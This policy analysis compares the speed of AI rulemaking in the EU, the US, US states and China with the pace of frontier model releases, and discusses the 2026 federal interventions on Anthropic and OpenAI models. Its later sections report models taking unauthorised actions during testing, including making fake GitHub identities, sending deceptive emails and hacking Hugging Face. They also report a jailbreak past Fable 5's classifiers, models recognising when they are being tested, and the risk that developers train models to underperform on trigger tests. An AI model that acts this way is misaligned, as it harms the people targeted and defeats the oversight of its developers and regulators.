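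These averages make the EU look a little faster than it is, because they include only laws that passed. For example, a 2016 proposal on coordinating social security was still unfinished in 2024, after member governments had twice rejected a provisional deal. The averages also count only the time until a law is signed, and a company may not have to comply until years later. The AI Act took about three years from proposal to adoption, which was slower than average.

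But files that passed at first reading under the urgent procedure took an average of 1.7 months. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Adoption of OLP acts* (2025) also notes that Parliament and the Council settled 118 laws without their usual three-way talks with the Commission. The ordinary procedure is therefore slow partly by choice. Parliament admits that moving quickly sometimes prevented full democratic scrutiny, and its members wanted to return to normal methods as soon as they could. They seem unlikely to agree to treat AI models as the same kind of emergency before a serious accident.

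Laws often leave technical detail to standards, which have their own timetable. In ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, complains that an AI risk management standard took four to five years to develop. ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, developed the standard. The figure is one participant's remark, with no starting date, though people now repeat it as though someone had measured it. It is plausible, since experts from many countries have to agree on the text, but it is weaker evidence than the figures for laws.

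### How often companies release models

The time between releases depends on what counts as a release. The table lists headline launches between April and November 2026, using dates from Anthropic, Epoch AI, Artificial Analysis and Free Press Journal. For OpenAI, it uses the months when outside testers' results appeared, so the gap is approximate.

| Developer | Launch | Next launch listed | Gap |
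|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview, April 7 | Claude Fable 5, June 9 | 63 days |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, June 9 | Claude Fable 5.2, November 9 | 153 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, September | GPT-6.2 Astra, November | about 60 days |
| Google | First Gemini 4 release, October 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon, October 28 | 27 days |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon, October 28 | Gemini 4 Neon, November 18 | 21 days |

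The median gap between launches is about two months. That is based on a small sample of five gaps over eight months, and the list leaves out lesser models such as Claude Opus 5.5. Two of the launches, Mythos Preview and Gemini 4 Carbon, were open only to selected users. The gaps are shorter if every product counts. Google released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks, an average of 16 days apart, and the four Flash models that Fortune counted in 106 days were about five weeks apart.

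### What a release changes

Some of these launches changed a great deal and others very little. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, helps to tell them apart. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous record, set by GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so that gain equaled about four months of progress at the usual rate. Eight days after Claude Fable 5.2 launched, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with it, so the two releases advanced the frontier only once.

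Other releases matter because they are cheap. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's overall score at about 15% of the cost per task. It ranked Gemini 4 Neon only third overall, but the model did about as well as Fable 5.2 as a coding agent, at half the cost. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching any given score falls about 13-fold a year. Some drops are much steeper. The cost of getting 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

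Abilities can also appear faster than averages suggest. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test in which players must work out how unfamiliar environments behave. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored below 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% on the standard setup, according to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, a result that ARC Prize verified. That gain of about 30 points came from better software around the same model, so a regulator watching only launch dates would have missed it.

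The length of tasks that AI can complete shows a similar trend. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. Later models can complete much longer tasks. None of these measures is obviously the right one for a legislator. For example, a rule about hacking should follow hacking ability, which may rise faster or slower than a general index.

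### Twenty-six releases per rule

The rules GAO reviewed took an average of 4.3 years. At one headline model every two months, a developer would release about 26 models in that time. Critics of AI regulation like to use such numbers, but they vary widely with when the count starts and which models are included. Measured from the proposal, the median rule took about one year, enough time for six headline models. If every Gemini 4 model counts, at 16 days apart, the total over 4.3 years is almost 100.

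At this ratio, a rule written around one named model would be useless, because the developer would probably have replaced that model many times before the rule applied. An approval rule would also create a lot of work, since officials would have to decide all 26 cases.

The ratio is much weaker evidence when a rule has a general trigger. Suppose that in March 2026 an agency had proposed safety duties for any model scoring above 50% on ARC-AGI-3. The rule would have looked pointless because no model came close to that score. Eight months later, in November, it would have covered the best models of both Anthropic and OpenAI. An agency that took until then to finish the rule would have been on time, regardless of how many models came out in between.

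Falling prices cause trouble for such a rule later. If prices fall 13-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI gives, a job that takes $100,000 of computing today would cost about $1,400 after 20 months, the length of an average EU procedure. An ability that only the richest developers can offer when lawmakers draft a rule may be common among small ones soon after the rule applies. Fixed compute thresholds also catch more companies as training runs grow. A slow rule can therefore cover too many companies as well as too few, which links the complaint that rules are slow to the complaint that they shut out small firms.

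It would be fairer to compare the time a rule takes with how much models improve than with how many are released. Over the same 20 months, one developer would release about ten headline models, but the best score on Epoch AI's index would rise by about 23 points, between four and five times the gain from GPT-6 Astra to Fable 5.2. That is still a lot of change to cover in one law.

### Measuring the lag itself

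Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, proposes to measure the delay directly. The paper is about robots and their effects on work, but most of the method would carry over to frontier models. Liu divides the delay into three parts:

- Observational lag is the time until outsiders can reliably see that companies are using a new system and what it does.
- Institutional lag runs from a confirmed signal to a substantive response.
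- Distributive lag is the time until support reaches the workers or regions that lose out.

The most useful part of the proposal is its strict definition of a response. An authority counts as responding only when it changes an enforceable duty, opens a formal review, or funds or delivers support. Speeches and early consultations do not count. Liu also wants to record the share of the industry that official reporting covers, because a government that reacts within days to the few systems it hears about could otherwise seem faster than it is.

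Liu offers no measurements, but the observational lag can be estimated for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff had an early version for six weeks before the company published its account of the model, so the lag for the general public was at least six weeks. That is far shorter than any rulemaking, but it is most of the time between model releases.

Publishing test results promptly may not end this lag for dangerous abilities. Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often recognise when they are being tested, so a company's tests could miss such an ability.

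Institutional lag is easier to shorten. Liu recommends agreeing in advance on triggers that start a response when an indicator passes a set level. For frontier models, the indicator might be the number of companies above a compute threshold, or the price at which anyone can buy a particular hacking ability. Officials would still have to investigate and decide, but they would not have to wait for a legislature to notice the change.

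## AI laws made while the technology changed

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft sorted AI systems by what people would use them for, which left no place for general-purpose models. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring, and set heavy requirements for those it listed as high-risk, such as screening job applicants or marking exams.

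EU member governments began drafting an article on general-purpose AI for the AI Act in late 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Their agreed position of December 2022 included such an article but left the details for later. Parliament's version of June 2023 was the first to spell out duties for the developers of the largest models. Negotiators were still arguing over these duties in the last weeks of talks in December 2023. Emborg noted in Verfassungsblog that companies were lobbying to leave such models out of the Act.

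The duties stayed in the Act, which entered into force on August 1, 2024. Its parts apply from different dates, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved some of those dates when it amended the Act in July 2026.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on eight practices |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
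| December 2, 2026 | A ninth ban, on "nudification" apps and AI-generated child abuse material |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses (originally August 2, 2026) |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products (originally August 2, 2027) |

The model duties therefore began 32 months after ChatGPT appeared, and the Commission could enforce them after 44 months. The critics are right that this was too late for the models that started the argument, though the Act does cover their successors. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, three months before the duties began, and any model already on the EU market in August 2025 has until August 2027 to comply.

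### Four broad duties and a code

All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Washington think tank CSIS compares nine sets of frontier AI rules, points out that the Act gives almost no detail on how to carry out these four additional duties. Legislators deliberately left the detail out because the technology was so new.

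Independent experts wrote the Code of Practice for the EU AI Act between autumn 2024 and July 2025, with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners. Companies can choose to sign the Code and use it to show that they comply with the Act. Those that don't sign have to show compliance in some other way.

The Act requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the Code adds deadlines: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Act lets companies test their own models, but the Code also calls for outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the company can't find anyone qualified. Companies objected that this went further than the Act. Their objection had some merit, although a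 voluntary code can include more than the law requires.

The experts missed the Act's May 2, 2025 deadline for the Code, which came out on July 10, 23 days before the duties began. The delay was not a serious problem because the Commission could not fine anyone for the first year after the duties began, and it spent that year helping companies comply.

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues in *A Moving Target* that the EU repeatedly wrote rules for a technology that then changed. In his account, the Act first regulated finished systems just as general-purpose models took over. Lawmakers then added rules built around large training runs and checks before release. By the time those rules applied, developers were getting much of their progress from letting models compute for longer in use, and were updating them continually. Leicht accepts that the Code fixed some of these problems.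 His criticism applies much more to the Act's test for which models to cover than to the four duties, none of which depends on how a developer builds a model. A company can evaluate and secure a model whether it improves through longer computation or through a larger training run.

The arrangement's weakness is its patchy membership. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

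### The oldest rules apply last

The high-risk rules were in the Commission's first draft and will now apply six years and seven months after that draft. The model duties, which Parliament first wrote out in 2023, have applied since 2025. The duties written later took effect first, which suggests that the pace of AI was not the main cause of the delay.

A lack of technical standards held up the high-risk rules. The Act requires, for example, that a high-risk system be suitably accurate and robust, but leaves standards bodies to specify what a manufacturer must measure and how. A company that follows the official standard is presumed to comply. The Commission asked the European standards organisations to finish their standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Many member governments were also late in setting up the authorities to supervise the rules. The amending regulation, usually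 called the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives both delays as its reasons for postponing the high-risk duties by 16 months for listed uses and a year for products.

The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025. Parliament approved the final text on June 16, 2026, the Council followed on June 29, and it entered into force on July 27, six days before the main high-risk duties would have started. Eight months is fast for the EU, where the average is 20, but the wait was still difficult for companies. A company that had spent heavily to be ready by August 2 probably did worse than one that had counted on a postponement, which could discourage companies from preparing for the next deadline.

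The Omnibus left the duties on models unchanged, so the delay did not apply to frontier developers. The postponement is evidence against making a rule depend on standards that nobody has written, but it does not show that the EU cannot keep up with frontier models.

The Omnibus also still exempts high-risk systems already on sale when the rules start, until their design changes significantly. This exemption could cover the software in a lift for many years. It should cover much less of the software that runs on frontier models if officials decide that replacing the underlying model is a significant change.

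The Omnibus also added the ninth ban in the table, which prohibits apps that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. These apps had spread since 2024. The ban applied about a year after the Commission proposed the Omnibus. Legislators could move that quickly because the Act already had a list of prohibited practices, with definitions and penalties, so they only had to agree on a new entry.

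### The first weeks of enforcement

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order changes and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on August 26 that the Commission had used its powers that week, so the August 29 date given in a legal briefing on Mondaq is too late for the first requests.

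Officials asked developers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model after release. They also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions about copyright. The requests are only a first step, but officials took it within three weeks, which is fast.

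The duties seem to have had some effect even before the Commission could enforce them. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July, when nobody could yet fine the company for breaking the Act, and Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the Act. This is only one case, and the hack was so public that OpenAI could hardly have hidden it.

The AI Office has few people for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models. A Commission official gave Soares slightly different figures: 38 in the AI safety team, 34 in regulation and compliance, and 145 in the whole office. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts in the 2027 budget. It can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts.

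If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each launch a major model every two months, that makes 18 launches a year, or about two members of the safety team per launch, even if the team looks at no other developers. Companies can release models without waiting for the AI Office, so if it is short of staff, officials will probably never check much of what companies tell them. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models, which seems sensible for so small a team.

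### An order that lasted 15 months

The first binding US rule for frontier developers was part of Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023. Among many other things, the order used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilisation, to make companies report to the Commerce Department when they trained very large models. They had to describe their plans, how they protected the models' weights and what their safety tests had found. The order gave the department 90 days to start collecting this information.

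The order was quick to issue and easy to undo because no legislature had to vote on it. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly, but never finalized it. Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. No change in AI had made the reports obsolete by then. CSIS found that most state bills still use the order's compute threshold as their reference point.

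### California's two attempts

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the legislature passed it by the end of August. It would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols, hire auditors and be able to shut a model down completely, including copies under their control. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were. Experts told CSIS that even committed European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

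Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He wrote that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and that it could give the public "a false sense of security about controlling this fast-moving technology" because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended transparency, whistleblower protections and outside evaluation.

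According to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53, on January 7, 2025, and it became law on September 29, exactly a year after the veto. Large developers must now publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new model, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers. It leaves out the vetoed bill's shutdown requirement and its duties on computing clusters. Legislators added mandatory outside audits in July 2025 but removed them before the final vote.

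SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026, though a few provisions start later (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026). CSIS gives January 2027, but that is the date for New York's law.

Newsom's technical objection to SB 1047 applies almost as well to SB 53, which also concentrates on the largest developers. An early version of SB 53 told the attorney general to ask the legislature for wider coverage if smaller developers became dangerous, but the final law left this out. Legislators had made the duties much lighter than in SB 1047 without addressing small, dangerous models, and Newsom signed the bill. This makes it hard to believe that his main concern about SB 1047 was that it would become outdated.

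### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California had finished its own law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but complained that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed with legislators to change it. She signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

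The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repealed the entire first text of RAISE and substituted one close to California's. An earlier draft had singled out models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Distillation was topical after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025. But a developer that found another way to make small models powerful would have escaped the provision, and legislators dropped the reference to distillation before the law took effect.

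The final text requires little that a careful developer doesn't already do. A large developer must publish a safety framework and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with its reasons within 30 days. Any company that trains a frontier model, large or small, must also publish a report by the time it releases the model. The report covers basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and large developers must add summaries of their tests for catastrophic risk. A system card counts as the report, so a document like the one Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview could be enough. The fine for failing to publish, or for breaking one's own framework, is up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

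Duties this general will not age quickly, because the developer fills in the content. The definition of an incident is more specific, and it already looks dated. New York requires a report within 72 hours of a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

- Someone steals or alters a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true, such as a cyberattack by a model that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.
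- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Because the Hugging Face hack injured nobody, a company in OpenAI's position could argue that only the last item might apply, and then dispute whether its model had deceived anyone. California's list, which was already law in July, is nearly the same. The EU's Code deals with that summer's incidents much better because it sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches whether or not anyone is hurt. New York's law at least provides for revision, since from 2028 the office that runs it must report every year and recommend any changes it thinks necessary.

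Illinois became the third state with such a law when its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), which describes it as modelled largely on the California and New York laws. It differs mainly in requiring an annual independent audit, an idea both of those states had dropped. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits begin a year later. A law firm and a lobbying firm disagree about whether anything else is delayed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the duty to have a safety framework also starts in 2028, whereas MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) lists only the audits as delayed. The difference matters little to a company that must publish a framework for California anyway.

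### Four months in China

China had binding rules for chatbots before any of these governments did. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft measures on generative AI on April 11, 2023, and took comments for a month. In July, it and six other agencies issued the final version, called "interim measures". These took effect on August 15, 126 days after the draft and less than nine months after ChatGPT appeared.

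The agencies could issue the measures without a vote in the legislature. They also reused duties from China's earlier rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, and on synthetic images, audio and video, in force since January 2023. These duties include labelling artificial content and filing algorithms with the regulator. Some companies must also pass a security assessment before they offer a service to the public.

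A month of comments changed the draft considerably. It had made providers responsible for the truth and accuracy of their training data, which no developer of a large language model could have guaranteed. The final text requires them to take effective measures to improve both. The agencies also dropped a three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced forbidden content, and they exempted research and any system not offered to the public in mainland China.

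So officials can regulate a new kind of AI within months. Unlike the American laws, though, these measures mainly cover what a public chatbot tells its users, including political content. They would largely not apply to a company that used a dangerous model only in-house.

### What the fast cases had in common

The table shows the time from each rule's first public text to its first duties for developers. It leaves out Illinois because an amendment there replaced the whole text of an existing bill, which makes the starting point hard to determine.

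| Rule | First public text | Final adoption | Duties begin | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | October 2023 | January 2024 | 3 |
| China's interim measures | April 2023 | July 2023 | August 2023 | 4 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | March 2026 | January 2027 | 22 |
| AI Act, model duties | June 2023 | June 2024 | August 2025 | 26 |
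| AI Act, listed high-risk uses | April 2021 | June 2024 | December 2027 | 79 |

The two fastest rules came from executive branches that already had the legal power to act. How long the legislatures took depends heavily on where one starts counting. SB 53 took a year, but it drew on the arguments over SB 1047. Counting from that earlier bill, California took 23 months, about as long as New York. The EU has a longer procedure, and its law also covered AI in hiring, schools, policing and machinery.

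CSIS observes that the heaviest state proposals failed, while those that mirrored what companies already did became law. Copying company practice may be why the successful laws passed quickly. New York's legislature acknowledged doing something like this in S. 8828, which states that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily.

But the dates don't support that explanation. SB 1047 went well beyond company practice, yet it passed the legislature in under seven months, while the milder SB 53 took eight. California's legislative calendar, which forces a decision by late summer, probably affected the timing of both bills more than their content did. New York passed its tougher version in about three months, then spent nine more making it milder. China's measures were the quickest of all to go through a public consultation, and they drew on the state's existing controls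 over online content.

Copying company practice seems to have made governors willing to sign and shortened the time companies needed to prepare. Newsom signed SB 53 only 94 days before it took effect, which was reasonable because the largest developers already had frameworks to publish. Illinois required a yearly independent audit, which most of those developers did not have, and had to give them and the auditors until 2028 to prepare. Europe's high-risk rules are an extreme case of this problem, since companies could not prepare properly for requirements that lacked standards.

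A law that copies common practice can still change what companies do, because not all of them follow that practice. In 2024, leading developers promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks and keep to them. CSIS cites a tracker that later gave Anthropic a B– for its record on these promises and every other leading lab a C or worse. Under the state laws, a company can no longer abandon its framework quietly, but it can weaken the framework without any official's approval as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change.

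To avoid a long wait for stricter duties, legislators could pass them early and have them take effect when models reach a stated ability. Leicht doubts that this would work, because developers might train a model to do badly on the test that triggers the duties, and politicians get little credit for a law that does nothing for years. The first problem is serious, because a company that faces new costs if its model scores well has a reason to want a low score. Illinois avoided this problem by setting a fixed date, January 1, 2028, for its audits to begin.

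## Government review of models before release in 2026

None of the American state laws requires a developer to ask permission before releasing a model, but in June 2026 the federal government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to hold back one of its own. Both interventions took effect within days, without needing a new statute.

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that Anthropic and OpenAI had already been submitting unreleased models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, since 2024. But those tests were voluntary, and the companies decided when to release their models.

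### The order of June 2

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, giving the government 30 days with a model before release. A draft that Politico published on May 22 would have given it 90 days. Trump put off signing the draft after objections from industry and from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, according to a consultant quoted in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

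*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House order, gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmark of hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency would use the benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get it early. The order explicitly does not require licensing or preclearance of new models.

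The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, though people often describe them as a wait before public release. The public may get the model well after the partners do. If the partners have it to themselves for two weeks, the public waits 44 days from the start of the review. The order sets no limit on how long the partners' stage can last.

The framework was due on August 1. Both cases below happened before then, when the government had announced a review process but had not yet designed it.

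### Five weeks, day by day

The dates below come mainly from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) and reports by the news site Axios.

| Date | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Early June | | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discusses the model at the White House |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners | |
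| June 12 | The Commerce Department bars foreign access, and Anthropic withdraws both models | |
| June 15 | Anthropic's technical staff meet Commerce officials | |
| June 24 | | Altman speaks to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick |
| June 26 | Commerce lets listed organisations use Mythos 5 | OpenAI releases the model to about 20 companies |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls | |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores Fable 5 | |
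| July 7 | | OpenAI announces a public launch |
| July 9 | | OpenAI releases the model to the public |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards, including smaller AI systems called classifiers that block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer, so Anthropic offered it only to partners that would use it to defend their own software.

### Whom the directive barred

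Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times. It threatened criminal and civil penalties and didn't explain why the restriction was necessary.

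Accounts differ on who this covered. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a ban on any foreign national, including the company's own employees, which seems to mean everyone without US citizenship. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the export regulations do not treat lawful residents as foreign persons, so an engineer with a green card could presumably have kept working. The letter was also broader than Anthropic's description in one way, because it restricted where the model could go regardless of who used it. It did not bar American customers in the United States, but an American on a business trip to Paris may have lost access if using a model remotely counts as exporting it.

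That customer lost access anyway. Anthropic says that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. This is believable, since online services don't usually ask about a customer's immigration status. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, in the newsletter Transformer, argues that officials wanted the model blocked for everyone and knew that an order about foreigners would have that effect.

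An official told Axios that the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. According to Sacks, whose account appears in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the government asked Anthropic to fix a flaw or pull the model, and Anthropic refused. Neither request concerned foreigners, so the government probably used export control because it was the legal tool available, and the model's total withdrawal was at least predictable.

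Access during the partial return was also granted by organisation. In his letter of June 26, Lutnick let the entities on a list called Annex A and their foreign employees use Mythos 5, and he restored access for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list at any time. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place for four more days.

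### The security reasons

The public learned the government's reasons second-hand. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a jailbreak, a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Sacks said the jailbreak gave a user "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put its product ahead of safety.

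Anthropic replied that the findings were minor. In its tests, three other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same exploit code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's older and smaller models. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane.

If Anthropic's comparison is right, attackers could still get the same capabilities elsewhere after Fable 5 was withdrawn. But Anthropic had a stake in the result, and the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained. Someone who tried harder might have obtained more. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Officials who believed this had some reason to act before they were sure how much the jailbreak made possible.

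The official who spoke to Axios gave a separate reason, that the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems. That argument would hold even if Amazon's jailbreak was minor, since someone would probably find a worse one eventually. The June order had given agencies 30 days, until July 2, to prioritise their cyber defences, and Commerce lifted the controls on June 30. The timing fits the official's account, though it could be a coincidence.

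Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but interrupts harmless programming work more often. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. The Miami Herald quoted a person close to the company as saying the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before the launch. If that is true, officials had finished a review and other officials disregarded it three days after the launch, so slow testing was not the problem.

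Later events supported the government's general worry more than its specific complaint. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations while it was testing models' hacking abilities, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that the models created fake identities on the software site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute had given the models internet access and turned off key safeguards, so the test setup differed from what customers were using. These actions and the Hugging Face hack all happened during testing, so a review that controls only the release date would not have prevented them.

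### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when two White House offices asked the company to release it first to a small group of approved partners. Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Axios's source said the model had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure of the safeguards.

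OpenAI did not think the model was very dangerous. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of three versions, found bugs and some components of an attack but did not assemble a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI agreed to the request anyway because it thought this was the quickest route to a public launch, but said such a process should not become the long-term default.

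It is unclear how much control the government had over who the first customers were. OpenAI wrote that it had told officials which partners were participating, but Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government approved each one.

CAISI did more testing, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer its questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had given the company its approval. A White House official disputed this, saying "No such permission is required or granted" (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). A week earlier, Lutnick had written that his department worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

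The official may have been right on the narrow legal point. The export order required Anthropic to have a licence, and no such order applied to OpenAI. But refusing would have been risky for OpenAI, which had just seen its main competitor lose two models overnight.

### Days lost

Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 days if the count stops when Commerce lifted the controls, or 19 if it stops when Anthropic restored the model. GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days after its limited release. The table compares these delays with the typical two-month gap between one developer's headline launches in 2026, and with the usual rise of about 14 points a year in the best score on Epoch AI's capability index.

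| Delay | Days | Share of a 60-day release interval | Rise in the best score over that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 13 | 22% | 0.5 points |
| Fable 5 | 19 | 32% | 0.7 points |
| Longest review under the June order | 30 | 50% | 1.2 points |
| Longest review under the May draft | 90 | 150% | 3.5 points |

Neither model was out of date when it reached the public. Fable 5 lost about an eighth of its 153 days as Anthropic's newest flagship.

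A fixed delay does not necessarily reduce the number of releases either. If a company finishes a model every 60 days and each one waits 30 days, customers still get a new model every 60 days, each a month later. A 90-day review would have been harder to run, because the second model would arrive while officials were still testing the first. With three such companies, officials would have had four or five models under review at any time.

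Anthropic's case was worse for customers than the six-day difference suggests, because Fable 5's users lost a product they already had, while nobody outside OpenAI's small group had yet built anything on GPT-5.6. Spencer Fane notes that many contracts did not address a gap this long, which was longer than the outages that service credits usually cover but perhaps too short to justify ending the contract.

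These two delays are a poor guide to how long future ones will last. Both companies went through an improvised process during the same few weeks. They are also the cases that made the news, and a model that officials tested and passed in three days would have attracted no attention. Companies kept releasing models quickly afterwards, which is evidence against a general slowdown. But without a public record of reviews, it is impossible to tell whether officials worked fast or never looked at most of those models.

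### A framework that few companies have seen

Officials finished the framework on time and presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies on August 4. The first three had already commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House decided not to publish the framework, and it was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Even company representatives who attended the presentation were relying largely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on incident reporting.

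Outsiders know the framework's contents from people who attended. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), these attendees describe a covered model as one that is closed, state-of-the-art and a risk to national security, though officials did not clearly define the last two conditions. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the developer's employees can make only limited use of it.

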